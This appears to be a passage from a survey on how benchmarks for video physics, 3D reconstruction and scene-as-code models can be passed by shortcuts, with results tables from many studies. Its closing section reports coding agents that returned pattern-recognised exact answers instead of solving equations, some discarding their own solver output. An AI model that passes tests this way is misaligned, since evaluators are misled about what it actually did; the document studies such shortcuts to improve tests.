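Another way to separate observation from memory is to show scenes that break ordinary expectations. *InfiniteWorld* (Zhang, Cheng and Peng, 2026) simulates scenes in which gravity may be stronger, weaker or upside down, floors may be unusually slippery, and balls may bounce higher each time. It also varies air resistance and adds a force that pushes moving objects sideways. The benchmark has 15,229 questions about 3,382 videos, and about a third of the questions involve normal physics.

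The model's five tasks are to identify which law has changed, estimate a physical quantity, compare an object's height at two times, compare the motion with what would happen under normal physics, and judge whether a third video follows the same altered laws as two others.

Zhang and colleagues tested every question in five ways without changing its wording or answer:

- text only
- frames from the simulator, in order
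- the same simulator frames, shuffled
- frames from a more realistic version of the video, made by an AI video generator, in order
- the same realistic frames, shuffled

The visual gain is the score with ordered simulator frames minus the score with text only. The order effect is the score with ordered simulator frames minus the score with the same frames shuffled. Results for five of the models were:

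| Model | Text only | Ordered | Shuffled | Visual gain | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.65% | 55.90% | 43.75% | 19.25 | 12.15 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.41% | 47.54% | 45.35% | 14.13 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.12% | 44.84% | 35.38% | 11.72 | 9.46 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.67% | 45.76% | 42.75% | 10.09 | 3.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.93% | 27.68% | 27.26% | −3.25 | 0.42 |

Qwen3-VL-32B gained a lot from the frames but very little from their order. It may have used clues such as a ball floating near the top of the picture, which suggests upside-down gravity even when the frames are shuffled. GPT-5.6 Sol lost most of its gain when the frames were shuffled, so its answers depended much more on how the scene changed over time. Its score also fell by 8.06 points with the realistic videos, but this drop is harder to interpret because the conversion may have altered details that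 the question depended on.

The order effect could underestimate what models can do, because models received only 12 frames from each video, with no timestamps. In the height comparisons, the two times in a question never both fell exactly on a frame, so even a capable solver had to guess how the times matched the frames.

### The preference for normal physics

In the law-identification task, one option is always that the physics is normal. Zhang and colleagues counted how often models wrongly chose this option for altered scenes. The last column below is calculated from their overall scores and the number of questions of each kind.

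| Model | Chose "normal" for altered scenes, text only | Same, with video | Correct on altered scenes, with video | Correct on normal scenes, with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94.76% | 63.69% | 21.29% | about 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.37% | 34.62% | 31.23% | about 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.25% | 10.05% | 59.07% | about 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.77% | 4.65% | 52.93% | about 14% |

Qwen3.8-27B still called most altered scenes normal after seeing them. Zhang and colleagues asked each question twice with the options in different positions, and the model still preferred to answer "normal", so this was not just a habit of choosing a particular option number. The model would have scored about 91% on a benchmark with only normal scenes, which would have hidden the problem.

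Not all models show this preference, however. GPT-5.6 Luna rarely chose "normal" for either altered or normal scenes. A model that rarely calls altered scenes normal may therefore tend to report changes whether or not there are any, so designers should report accuracy on both kinds of scene.

Recognising a change is also easier than measuring it. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered "yes" 86.23% of the time when a third video followed the same altered laws as the first two, but it correctly answered "no" only 31.82% of the time when the third video had the same laws altered by a different amount.

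### When text beats video

On the questions that ask for a number, some models did better without the video. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 43.78% with text only and 36.22% with ordered frames, while Qwen3-VL-2B fell from 50.20% to 39.72%. GPT-5.6 Sol improved only slightly with the frames, from 49.02% to 51.63%.

The likely reason is that typical values are often correct. Of the 1,230 questions in this task, 599 are about scenes with normal physics, and a rough estimate can earn half credit. Zhang and colleagues wrote a rule that ignores the video and gives one of three fixed numbers, depending on the type of question. For the ratio of one bounce's height to the previous one, for example, it always answers 0.25. The rule scored 58.41%, more than any of the six models they compared it with. They chose the numbers after looking at the correct answers, so a solver new to the benchmark might not find them.

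A model that ignored the video would have kept about the same score, so a model whose score dropped may have tried to measure the motion and ended up further from the truth than its usual guess. To check whether a model is measuring or guessing, a designer could look only at questions whose correct answers are far from the typical value. One of the bounce questions has a correct ratio of 1.69, which means that each bounce is higher than the last and the restitution is √1.69 = 1.3. A solver that relies on ordinary experience would get this question wrong.

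### Idealised reference answers

Some of the benchmark's correct answers come from formulas. For questions that compare a scene with normal physics, Zhang and colleagues calculated heights from the equation for free fall, with the floor as a limit, and most distances from a formula for how far an object slides before stopping. They did not rerun the scene with normal settings. A solver that knows these formulas can get the accepted answer without working out what the objects would do when they collide.

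A solver that does work this out may lose credit. Suppose the ball from the earlier example falls from 1.00 m on the Moon, where gravitational acceleration is 1.62 m/s². After 0.81 seconds it is still falling and is about 0.47 m above the floor. On Earth it would have hit the floor by then and rebounded to 0.64 m, so the ball in the video is lower than it would be under normal gravity. But if the free-fall calculation stops at the floor, it puts the ball on Earth at 0 m, so the accepted answer is that the ball in the video is higher.

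Text patterns help in this task too. A rule that answers "lower" to questions about height and "the same" to questions about distance gets 58.86%, while GPT-5.6 Sol gets 68.69% with the video. The main finding about visual gain still holds without these questions. When Zhang and colleagues left out this task and the height comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol's gain rose from 19.25 to 21.61 points.

A designer with access to the simulator can rerun each scene under normal physics and take the correct answer from that run. Questions for which the simulation and the formula give different answers are especially useful, because a solver that relies on the formula will get them wrong.

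## Testing 3D reconstruction and new views

In some vision benchmarks, the model produces a 3D scene instead of answering a question. These benchmarks often score the scene by rendering it and comparing the result with a photograph. A close match does not prove that the shape is right, because many wrong shapes can produce the same picture.

### Wrong shapes that match the photographs

A photograph shows the direction of each visible point but not its distance. With focal length f, a point at (X, Y, Z) appears in the picture at (fX/Z, fY/Z), and so does the point (kX, kY, kZ) for any positive k. A solver can therefore match a photograph of a chair perfectly with a flat painted board, by moving each visible point of the chair along its line of sight onto the board.

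A second photograph from the side would normally reveal the board, but it may not if the solver can make each point change colour with the viewing direction. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, can do this. It is a network fitted to photographs of one scene taken from known camera positions. For every point x, the network gives a density σ(x), which describes the shape, and a colour c(x, d), which also depends on the viewing direction d. This lets it represent shiny surfaces, which look different from different sides. *NeRF++* (Zhang, Riegler and colleagues, 2020) shows that this dependence on direction also lets a network match the photographs with the wrong shape, a problem the paper calls the shape-radiance ambiguity.

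*Addressing the Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in View-Dependent Radiance Fields* (2022) illustrates the problem with three cameras and a single false point. Suppose the point floats in front of a wall, and the cameras' lines of sight through it reach a red, a white and a blue part of the wall. The point will match all three photographs if it looks red to one camera, white to another and blue to the third.

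Zhang and colleagues did this for a whole scene, using 50 computer-generated images of a bulldozer. They forced the density to form a sphere. For every pixel, they found the point where its line of sight meets the sphere, then trained the network to give the pixel's colour at that point when seen from that direction. Cameras that see the same point see it from different directions, so the colours never conflict. The sphere reproduced the training images very well but failed on new views.

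An ordinary NeRF usually avoids this. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong shape needs colours that change abruptly with viewing direction, which NeRF's design makes hard to represent. To test this, they replaced the colour network with a plain one that treats position and direction alike. They measured image quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), defined as 10 log₁₀(M²/E) decibels, where M is the largest possible pixel value and E is the mean squared error. On one scanned object, PSNR fell from 33.5 to 28.6 dB for views between the training views and from 28.4 to 21.7 dB for views beyond them. In the second case, the mean squared error grew almost fivefold. This fits their explanation, although the test didn't measure the shapes themselves.

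NeRF only partly protects against errors in shape. *Addressing the Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in View-Dependent Radiance Fields* converted a NeRF scene into a surface and found visible errors, especially where colour depended strongly on viewing direction. *Reducing Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in Radiance Fields with a Closed-Form Color Estimation Method* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2023) improved the shapes by adding a rendering method that depends only on the density and using it to constrain the density.

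A benchmark designer can detect a wrong shape, such as a sphere coloured to look like a bulldozer in the training views, by testing the solver on views it was not given. But if the training views are very close together, a solver can fill in the colours between them even with the wrong shape. The test therefore needs some views far from all the training views and, ideally, a scan of the real shape to compare with the solver's.

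### Recognition in place of reconstruction

Comparing shapes directly leaves another shortcut. Given one picture of a chair, a solver can recognise the kind of chair and return a similar one from its training data, without working out the shape of the chair in the picture. Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?*, built two probe solvers that could do nothing else:

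- The clustering solver sorts the training shapes into 500 groups and computes an average shape for each. A classifier then assigns the picture to a group, and the solver returns that group's average.
- The retrieval solver trains a network to place pictures near similar shapes in a shared space, then returns a training shape close to the test picture.

They compared clustering and retrieval with three leading networks of the time, AtlasNet, OGN and Matryoshka Networks, on 55 kinds of object from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models. The score was intersection over union (IoU), the volume two shapes share divided by the total volume they cover. Retrieval had the best mean and median scores, and clustering beat AtlasNet and OGN. For one motorcycle, the networks scored 0.38 to 0.47, clustering 0.46 and retrieval 0.57. The closest training shape scored 0.76, but a solver could find it only by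 knowing the answer.

Tatarchenko and colleagues conclude that the networks mainly recognised objects. They cite a statistical test that found, for most kinds of object, no significant difference between the distribution of the networks' scores and that of the probe solvers' scores. This is suggestive, but the test could have missed a difference. The retrieval solver's top score does show that the benchmark could be solved with a shortcut.

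Tatarchenko and colleagues recommend replacing IoU with the F-score, because IoU depends heavily on the inside of a solid object. Take a cube 100 units wide and a copy 96 units wide with the same centre. Their IoU is 96³/100³ = 0.88, even though their surfaces are at least 2 units apart everywhere. The F-score compares the surfaces. Precision is the share of points on the predicted surface that lie within a set distance of the true one. Recall is the share of points on the true surface that lie within that distance of the predicted one, and F = 2PR/(P + R). With the distance set to 1 unit, the two cubes score zero. The researchers suggest setting it to 1% of the width of the reconstructed volume, or less.

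They also changed the coordinate frame. In ShapeNet, all the chairs face the same way, so an average chair overlaps with most of them. In a viewer-centred frame, the solver has to produce the chair at the angle the camera sees. This lowered IoU slightly for OGN and Matryoshka Networks and more for retrieval. Part of retrieval's drop may have come from harder training, because every view of an object became a separate shape to learn.

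With both changes, retrieval was no longer the clear winner. The F-scores for four kinds of object were:

| Object | AtlasNet | OGN | Matryoshka | Retrieval | Closest training shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Bottle | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Car | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Chair | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

On chairs, AtlasNet and Matryoshka Networks scored higher than the closest training shape, so they were doing more than returning a stored chair. The comparison slightly favours them, because the closest shape was chosen by IoU and another training shape might have had a higher F-score. All the scores are low, and neither change fixes the dataset, in which a typical test shape is very similar to one in the training set.

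Later researchers have used retrieval as a control. *Detail Preserved Point Cloud Completion via Separated Feature Aggregation* (2020) reports that its network clearly beat a retrieval solver at completing partial 3D scans. However, the solver in that task starts with measured 3D points instead of a picture.

### Which cues newer models use

In *Cue3D*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied which cues more recent models use to reconstruct shape. They changed one property of the input picture at a time and measured how much worse the resulting shape became. They tested seven methods on 412 scanned household items and 500 toys. OpenLRM and SF3D predict the shape directly from the picture. CRM, LGM and InstantMesh first generate pictures of the object from other sides, while Trellis and Hunyuan3D-2 generate the shape in 3D.

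| Change to the picture | Effect on the shapes |
|---|---|
| Replace the texture with checks, noise, an unrelated pattern or plain grey, but keep the shading | Almost none for SF3D, Trellis and Hunyuan3D-2 |
| Remove the shading | Worse across methods |
| Widen the object's outline without changing its interior | Much worse for most methods, but Trellis was fairly stable |
| Cover part of the object | Much worse for every method |
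| Remove perspective | Worse, especially for OpenLRM and SF3D, but not for CRM, which trained on such pictures |
| Soften the edges | Slightly worse |
| Shuffle pixels within small squares | Worst for SF3D when the squares were small, and bad for every method when they were large |
| Redraw the object in an artistic style | Much worse |

The results on artistic styles are evidence that Trellis does not rely on recognition alone. A line drawing of a shoe is still recognisable as a shoe, but it lacks realistic shading. When Trellis received line drawings of the household items, its error rose from 39.6 to 51.3. These figures are Chamfer distances in thousandths. The Chamfer distance is the average distance from each point on one surface to the nearest point on the other.

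Unfamiliar shapes caused even more trouble. Li and colleagues tested the methods on Zeroverse, a set of objects made by sticking simple textured solids together at random. They measured the error over the whole object and over the part visible in the picture:

| Method | Household items, whole | Zeroverse, whole | Household items, visible part | Zeroverse, visible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SF3D | 61.6 | 90.3 | 25.7 | 38.6 |
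| InstantMesh | 54.5 | 89.5 | 24.0 | 46.8 |
| Hunyuan3D-2 | 41.8 | 78.1 | 19.1 | 35.5 |
| Trellis | 39.6 | 78.1 | 19.8 | 43.2 |

Any solver would do worse on the whole object when the shape is random, because the picture doesn't determine what the back looks like. The error on the visible part is more informative, and it roughly doubled for three of the four methods. Zeroverse objects may be harder simply because they are more intricate, so Li and colleagues also made hybrids from the household items. Replacing about an eighth of an object's volume with part of another raised Hunyuan3D-2's error by 20 points, an increase of about half.

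These results suggest that the models combine shading and outlines with a strong bias toward familiar shapes. They do not show that the models classify the object first and then retrieve its shape, because a bias toward symmetry would also help with toys and fail on random solids. Trellis and Hunyuan3D-2 tended to generate symmetrical backs for the Zeroverse objects, which fits this explanation.

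The results for individual cues are harder to interpret. A drawing or a flatly lit picture may be unlike anything in a model's training data, so unfamiliarity, as well as the missing cue, could increase the error. Widening the outline gives false information that a capable model might reasonably follow. A few badly misplaced points can also change the Chamfer distance a lot, as Tatarchenko and colleagues had shown. All the pictures show single objects without clutter, so the study doesn't establish which cues matter in ordinary photographs.

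### Camera codes that only blend images

New-view synthesis means rendering a scene from a position where no photograph was taken. Most methods need the camera position for every training photograph. Self-supervised methods can learn from unlabelled video because they infer their own camera codes, the numbers that specify which view to render.

*RayZer* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that assigns a camera code to every frame of a video, builds a scene from some of the frames, and renders the others using their codes. The model is trained to make the rendered frames match the real ones. Benchmark scoring uses the same procedure, so the model receives each target image before producing the code used to render it. On DL3DV, a collection of videos of real places, RayZer's PSNR was 24.4, compared with 23.7 for LVSM, a similar model that received camera positions from standard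 software.

A model can do well on this test if its codes describe how to blend nearby frames. Suppose a camera slides 1 m to the right and the target is the middle frame. A true camera code would mean "0.5 m to the right", but a code meaning "halfway between the first and last frames" would produce the same picture. When applied to another video, in which the camera rises 2 m, the true code still gives a view 0.5 m to the right of the start, while the blending code gives a view 1 m up.

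Jiang and colleagues checked whether RayZer's codes were 3D-aware. They averaged the codes of neighbouring frames to render the views in between, and the results were much better than copying the nearest frame. But a blending code could also pass this test, since it only covers views between known frames of the same video. When they shuffled the frames during training, PSNR fell from 24.4 to 20.6. They took this to mean that frame order helps a model learn camera positions, but the drop also fits the blending explanation.

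Mitchel, Ryu and Sitzmann (2025), in *True Self-Supervised Novel View Synthesis is Transferable*, devised a test that separates the two kinds of code:

1. Take five evenly spaced target frames from video A and compute their camera codes.
2. Build a scene from frames of an unrelated video, B.
3. Render scene B using the codes from A.
4. Use a separate program, VGGT, to estimate the camera path in the rendered frames and in the original frames from A.
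5. Compare the two paths. Their agreement is called True Pose Similarity.

They ran the test on 4,000 pairs of videos from each of four datasets, with RayZer, an earlier model called RUST, and their own model, XFactor. They also trained a small network, called a probe, to read the real camera positions from each model's codes. The table gives the share of camera rotations and directions of movement that were within 20° of the correct ones on DL3DV:

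| Model | Rotation, transferred | Movement, transferred | Rotation, probe | Movement, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XFactor | 98.0% | 87.9% | 100% | 96.1% |
| RUST | 84.3% | 31.8% | 95.5% | 78.6% |
| RayZer | 59.6% | 24.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% |

RayZer's codes contain information about the camera, since the probe correctly predicted the direction of movement from them in 85.0% of cases. But the renderer did not turn the same code into the same movement in a new scene. A benchmark designer who ran only the probe would have missed this failure.

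Mitchel and colleagues conclude that RayZer and RUST fail completely. That may be too strong, because a random direction would be within 20° only a few per cent of the time. Some agreement could come from movements common in all the videos, such as walking forward. Comparing the real paths of unrelated videos would show how much. Neither model had public code, so the researchers wrote their own versions. RayZer's developers confirmed that the RayZer version was faithful, but the RUST version differed somewhat from the original.

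A model could pass this test by ignoring scene B and redrawing the frames of A, which follow the path perfectly. Mitchel and colleagues therefore say that designers must also check what the pictures show. They compared the overall statistics of the rendered and real frames, which measures image quality but can't confirm that each picture shows the right part of B. With computer-generated scenes, a designer could move the same virtual camera through both A and B and compare each rendered frame with the correct frame of B.

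The result also depends on VGGT. It worked well on mildly distorted videos, but RayZer's transferred frames were often poor, and some of RayZer's low score may come from VGGT's errors in estimating the camera path. COLMAP, an older program for estimating camera positions, failed on most of RayZer's transferred videos and many of XFactor's. The score uses angles, so it doesn't measure whether the overall length of the path is right.

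### Training changes that followed

XFactor differs from RayZer in two main ways. Its training begins with only one context image and one target, so there are no neighbouring frames to blend, and more context images are added at a later stage. It is also trained on a form of transfer. The training program makes two copies of each pair of images and hides complementary parts of them, so that the copies share the same camera movement but few pixels. The model computes a code from one copy and uses it to render the other, so storing pieces of the target image in the code is less useful.

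Mitchel and colleagues tested these choices separately, measuring how often the transferred movement was within 20° on DL3DV:

| Version | Correct movement |
|---|---|
| Two images, with transfer training | 76.6% |
| Two images, without transfer training | 70.4% |
| Two images, without transfer training, codes in the form of a rotation and a position | 58.6% |
| Transfer training, with an extra image for the renderer | 52.2% |
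| Transfer training, with an extra image for both the renderer and the part that computes the codes | 19.7% |

Extra images at the start of training hurt transfer the most. Writing the code as a rotation and a position, as RayZer does, also made transfer worse, so a code in the format of a camera position does not necessarily work as one.

Prestel, Baumann and colleagues (2026) report a related shortcut in *RayDer*. When a model receives many frames in order, its codes can record when a frame was taken instead of where the camera was. They trained their model with the frames in random order, having it start from a single frame, predict another, add it to the context and continue. By their strictest measure of movement, transfer accuracy rose from 18.2% to 39.1%. When they repeated the transfer test on DL3DV, their largest model scored 83% at the 20° threshold for movement, the same as XFactor,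 while RayZer scored 32%.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), some of whom helped develop RayZer, agree in *E-RayZer* that RayZer relied partly on interpolating between frames. They attribute this to labels that gave each frame's place in the sequence. Their new model drops these labels and represents the scene as 3D Gaussians, small coloured blobs with definite positions, instead of a list of numbers that only the renderer can decode. They say this eliminates shortcut solutions, and it does make simple blending much harder. But the blobs can change colour with the viewing direction, so the shape-radiance ambiguity can still arise. A designer would therefore need to check the blobs' positions against the real surfaces.

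## Testing scenes that a model writes as code

Some benchmarks ask a model to rebuild a scene by writing a program that produces a picture or video. Anyone can read the program, change a number in it and run it again, but most of these benchmarks score only how closely the output matches a reference. A program that passes may simulate the physics, or it may just move each object along a path fitted to the video.

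### A ball and a wall

Suppose a video shows a ball rolling at a steady 2 m/s towards a wall 3 m away and ends after 1.2 seconds. The ball travels 2.4 m, so it doesn't reach the wall. One program places the ball with the formula x = 2t. Another runs a simulator that moves the ball in small steps and checks for contact with the wall at each step. Both produce the same video, so comparing either one with the original can't distinguish the programs, even if the comparison uses the ball's exact position in every frame.

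An intervention test can distinguish the formula from the simulator. If someone raises the ball's speed to 4 m/s, the formula puts it at 4.8 m after 1.2 seconds, which is 1.8 m beyond the wall. In the simulator, the ball hits the wall after 0.75 seconds. With a restitution of 0.8, it rolls back at 3.2 m/s for the remaining 0.45 seconds and ends up 1.56 m from where it started.

The table shows the ball's final position after several changes. It includes a third program, which uses the same formula but stops the ball at 3 m.

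| Change | x = vt | x = vt, stopping at 3 m | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 m | 2.40 m | 2.40 m |
| Speed raised to 2.4 m/s | 2.88 m | 2.88 m | 2.88 m |
| Speed raised to 4 m/s | 4.80 m | 3.00 m | 1.56 m |
| Video extended to 2 seconds | 4.00 m | 3.00 m | 2.20 m |
| Wall moved to 2 m | 2.40 m | 2.40 m | 1.68 m |

The small increase in speed is uninformative because the ball still doesn't reach the wall. At 4 m/s, the program with the stop keeps the ball on the correct side, but it fails when the wall moves because the stop is fixed at 3 m instead of being tied to the wall's position.

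The original video doesn't show how bouncy the ball is. If the wall were soft clay, the ball would stop at 3 m, and the program that stops it there would be right. A fair test can require that the ball not pass through the wall, but it can't require a final position of 1.56 m unless the video also shows a bounce.

### Scores in 4DCodeBench

In 4DCodeBench, the benchmark from Shen and colleagues, agents rebuild scenes in 3D from 100 real videos and 100 synthetic ones. The agent receives each video with a fixed set of instructions. Its finished program must produce the whole scene without reading the video, and the graphics program Blender renders the result. The program must also save the shape of every object in every frame and the path of each piece of moving material.

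The overall score is the average of five groups of measures:

| Group | What it compares | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Visual features of the frames | All |
| 2D dynamics | Where moving objects appear, and how points move across the picture | All for the first measure, real for the rest |
| 2.5D geometry | Estimated depth from the camera | Real |
| 3D geometry | Visible surfaces in the first frame | Synthetic |
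| 3D dynamics | Paths and frame-to-frame movements in 3D | Synthetic |

None of these would distinguish between the ball programs, because they produce identical positions, and neither would the human ratings. In 3,587 comparisons, people chose which of two reconstructions was closer to the original, and their ranking of the models agreed closely with the overall scores. But the raters saw only the videos, so this agreement is not evidence that the programs contain the right physics.

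GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting had the best overall score, 0.79, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 0.78. Astra averaged 0.91 on the perceptual and 3D geometry groups but 0.67 on the two dynamics groups. The 18 models together also averaged higher on the static groups than on the dynamic ones.

The size of this gap depends partly on how the measures are scaled. The perceptual score is (1 + s)/2, where s is the average similarity between the features of matching frames, so frames with a similarity of zero score 0.5, while a moving object drawn in entirely the wrong place scores zero for overlap. A separate test gives better evidence that motion is harder. A vision-language model answered questions about the reconstructions and was generally right more often about the first frame than about the last frame or the key events.

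### How the programs produced motion

Of the programs, 67% calculated positions directly from the time, which Shen and colleagues call analytic motion. Another 19% used a simulation that the agent wrote, 10% used Blender's built-in physics, and 3% used keyframes, which are poses set at chosen moments. The analytic programs included smooth curves through chosen poses, formulas that displaced every point on a surface, and piles of material that the program reshaped in each frame to keep their volume constant.

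For a video of bread tearing, Claude Fable 5.1 simulated the material and let it break when the strain passed a threshold. GPT-6 Astra wrote a formula that moved the tear along the loaf.

The instructions do not specify a method, so using analytic motion, where objects follow prescribed paths, is not cheating. The instructions do forbid copying the video, for example by using its pixels to colour the objects. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that allowing prescribed paths limits what the score shows.

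A prescribed path is not always a shortcut, so 67% is not the share of programs that used one. Some videos show a robot arm or another object driven from outside the scene. Nothing in the scene explains the arm's motion, so a prescribed path is a reasonable way to describe it. The cloth or dough that the arm pushes is a better test of whether the program contains working physics.

The best scores for 3D motion came from models with very different habits. The last column below averages the two 3D motion measures.

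| Model and reasoning setting | Own simulation | Analytic motion | 3D dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 61% | 22% | 0.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 24% | 63% | 0.73 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 14% | 73% | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 51% | 25% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, max | 5% | 93% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash, extra high | 45% | 45% | 0.50 |

Across all 18 models, those that wrote more simulations tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Stronger models may be better at both simulated and analytic solutions, so this correlation doesn't show that simulating helped. Comparing simulated and analytic solutions to the same video would be more informative.

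Shen and colleagues suggest that future tests change the starting conditions or outside forces and ask for longer predictions. Changing the conditions or forces would be awkward in the present format because the programs take no inputs. To change the ball's speed, an evaluator would have to find the right number in each program and edit it by hand. If a program stores the ball's path as a list of positions, it may not contain such a number.

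### Predicting beyond the video

Longer predictions are easier to test, because the evaluator only has to hide the end of the video. *MPMWorlds* (Kovačič and Ellis, 2026) does this with 2D simulations of liquids, snow, sand and soft solids. Each video lasts 10 seconds, and the model sees about the first 2.5 seconds.

They compared a model that writes simulation code with one that generates video frames directly, after training both on the dataset. The code model wrote 15 programs for each video, and the evaluation kept whichever best matched the visible part. When the models received only the frames, the results were:

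| Measure | Simulation code | Generated video |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the amount of motion (lower is better) | 0.349 | 0.345 |
| Share of videos with abrupt false changes | 27.6% | 71.1% |
| Objects shrinking or vanishing (lower is better) | 0.095 | 0.427 |
| Overlap with the true objects (higher is better) | 0.316 | 0.578 |

The simulations were much more stable, but they often had things in the wrong place. When the code model also received a full description of the scene, including positions and materials, its overlap score rose to 0.512. Much of its difficulty therefore came from working out the scene from the frames.

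The study tests longer prediction well, but it provides little evidence about whether agents write fitted paths when they are free to choose, because the training programs were all simulators and the model received a simulator outline to fill in. Kovačič and Ellis also did not report changing the forces or starting conditions of a finished program.

They did find that programs that matched the visible part more closely tended to make better predictions. This may not hold for fitted paths. The formula x = vt matches the first 1.2 seconds of the ball video perfectly but fails at 1.5 seconds, when the ball should hit the wall. If the designer hid only the next 0.2 seconds, the formula would still pass. The hidden part has to include an event that can't be predicted by extending the visible motion.

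*VisPhyWorld* (Liang, Ku and colleagues, 2026) also tests prediction, using 209 short scenes of simple objects that fall, slide and collide. The model receives the first frame, a later one (typically the tenth) and usually a list of the objects. It then writes a program for the whole video. Liang and colleagues say the code allows controlled interventions, such as changing friction while keeping the layout fixed, but they report no test of this kind.

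Results from Liang and colleagues show how little some scores depend on physics. They had GPT-5 write programs for several graphics tools, including SVG, a drawing format with scripted animation and no physics, and Three.js, which they paired with a physics engine. The average motion error (lower is better) was 30.06 with SVG and 31.08 with Three.js, and the image scores were also nearly the same. Yet the researchers observed that objects in the SVG animations often stayed still or passed through each other.

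In another test, Liang and colleagues removed the later frame. A single frame can't show how fast an object is already moving, yet GPT-5's motion error fell slightly, from 28.23 to 26.94. The average rating from an AI judge that watched the videos also fell, from 2.70 to 1.60 out of 10, which means the judge rated them as worse. In the main comparison, Qwen3-VL-Plus with the tool p5.js had the lowest motion error, 20.82, but that combination also had the worst image scores of any model that wrote code. In one scene they examined, Qwen3-VL-Plus had a low error because its output was static or empty.

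### Correct laws with wrong numbers

Liang and colleagues also compared the numbers in the programs with the true parameters. The table gives each model's average error. Since none of these quantities can be negative, a program that always answered zero would have an average error equal to the average true value.

| Parameter | True average | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
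| Gravity | 9.82 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restitution | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Friction | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Mass | 1.25 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Initial speed | 2.59 | 2.07 | 1.69 | 2.39 |

All three models got gravity exactly right, but they could have done this by using the standard value for Earth without measuring anything. For restitution, always answering zero would have been more accurate than all three. Some of the restitution errors may be unavoidable, because an object's first bounce can come after the last frame the model is given.

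*PhySimCode* (Kundu, Gupta et al., 2026) found a similar weakness on a larger benchmark. A model watches a simulated video, states the physical laws involved, estimates the parameters and writes a program to reproduce the video. Ten models each attempted 2,430 videos covering 162 kinds of event, such as a spinning disc throwing cubes off its edge.

The models stated laws that were mostly correct as physics but did not fit the video well. This is the opposite of a fitted path, which has accurate numbers but no working law. When three AI judges rated whether the stated laws were correct as physics, the models averaged 4.27 to 4.93 out of 5. These ratings ignored the video, so a model could earn them by repeating textbook physics. When the judges compared the stated laws with those at work in the video, the averages were 1.51 to 2.47.

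Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered parameters best, but it estimated only 7.7% of them to within 20% of the true value. This figure counts a parameter as wrong if the model didn't name it. Of the parameters Sonnet did name, it estimated only 18.5% that accurately, which implies that it named roughly two-fifths of all the parameters.

Some parameters may also be impossible to recover, such as the mass of an object that never collides with another. A fairer score would leave out any parameter that could change without changing the video.

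The ten models also did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Kundu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on only ten hard examples, so the 7.7% does not establish a limit for current models.

The programs did less badly when judged by the videos they produced than by their parameter scores. People rated the videos from Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs 3.96 out of 5 for physical plausibility, but 2.86 for showing the same physics as the original. A benchmark that measured only how realistic the motion looked would have missed much of this difference.

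### Static objects

Programs for objects that don't move raise a similar problem. A good program for a chair might define a seat, a back and four legs, with a parameter for the seat height. Another might list thousands of points on the chair's surface. Both can produce the same shape, but only the first makes it easy to raise the seat and lengthen the legs to match.

In *3DCodeBench*, Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026) give easy editing as one of the main reasons to create 3D objects with code. Their benchmark covers 212 kinds of object, including bathroom sinks and lobsters. They check whether the program runs, compare pictures of the object from four sides with pictures of a reference object, and compare the two 3D shapes. People also vote on which of two objects they prefer.

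The scoring therefore covers more than appearance, but it does not check whether the program has sensible parts or whether someone can edit them. Gao and colleagues note that disconnected and floating parts are common even when a program runs. Such errors may lower the shape score, but a leg that stops a millimetre short of the seat would hardly affect it.

One of the picture scores had a correlation of 0.964 with the human votes across the 12 models. This correlation supports using the score in place of human votes on how an object looks, but it is not evidence about editing, because the voters did not edit anything.

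General checks on the quality of a 3D surface can favor weaker models. In 4DCodeBench, 97% of the surface pieces made by Muse Glimmer were watertight (had no holes), compared with 83% for GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting. But Muse Glimmer was one of the weakest models overall, with a score of 0.44. Shen and colleagues explain that simple shapes pass these checks easily, while better models attempt thin shells and broken fragments that are hard to build cleanly.

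A benchmark designer could test editing directly by asking the model for a program that takes a specified input, such as the seat height of a chair. The evaluator would raise the seat by 10 cm and check that the legs still reach both the floor and the seat. 3DCodeBench could readily add this test because its reference objects come from generators with adjustable parameters. The evaluator could make the same change in the generator and compare the two chairs.

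### Solving an equation or recovering its answer

The best evidence on how to detect a recovered answer comes from outside vision. In *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, Linghu and Wang (2026) studied agents that write programs to solve equations, such as those for heat and waves. Test designers often choose the answer first and work out the equation from it. For example, they choose u = sin(πx) and calculate −u″ = π² sin(πx). An agent given the right-hand side is supposed to solve for u numerically on a grid, but it may instead recognise the pattern and write down sin(πx).

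An agent using GPT-5.2 attempted 290 tasks five times each, and 1,162 of the 1,450 runs passed. In 1,037 of the passing runs, the agent solved the equation numerically. In 120, it recovered the exact answer and returned it directly, and in the other five it ran a solver but returned the recovered answer instead of the solver's result. These 125 runs made up 10.8% of the passes. As in 4DCodeBench, the original instructions did not forbid returning a recovered answer.

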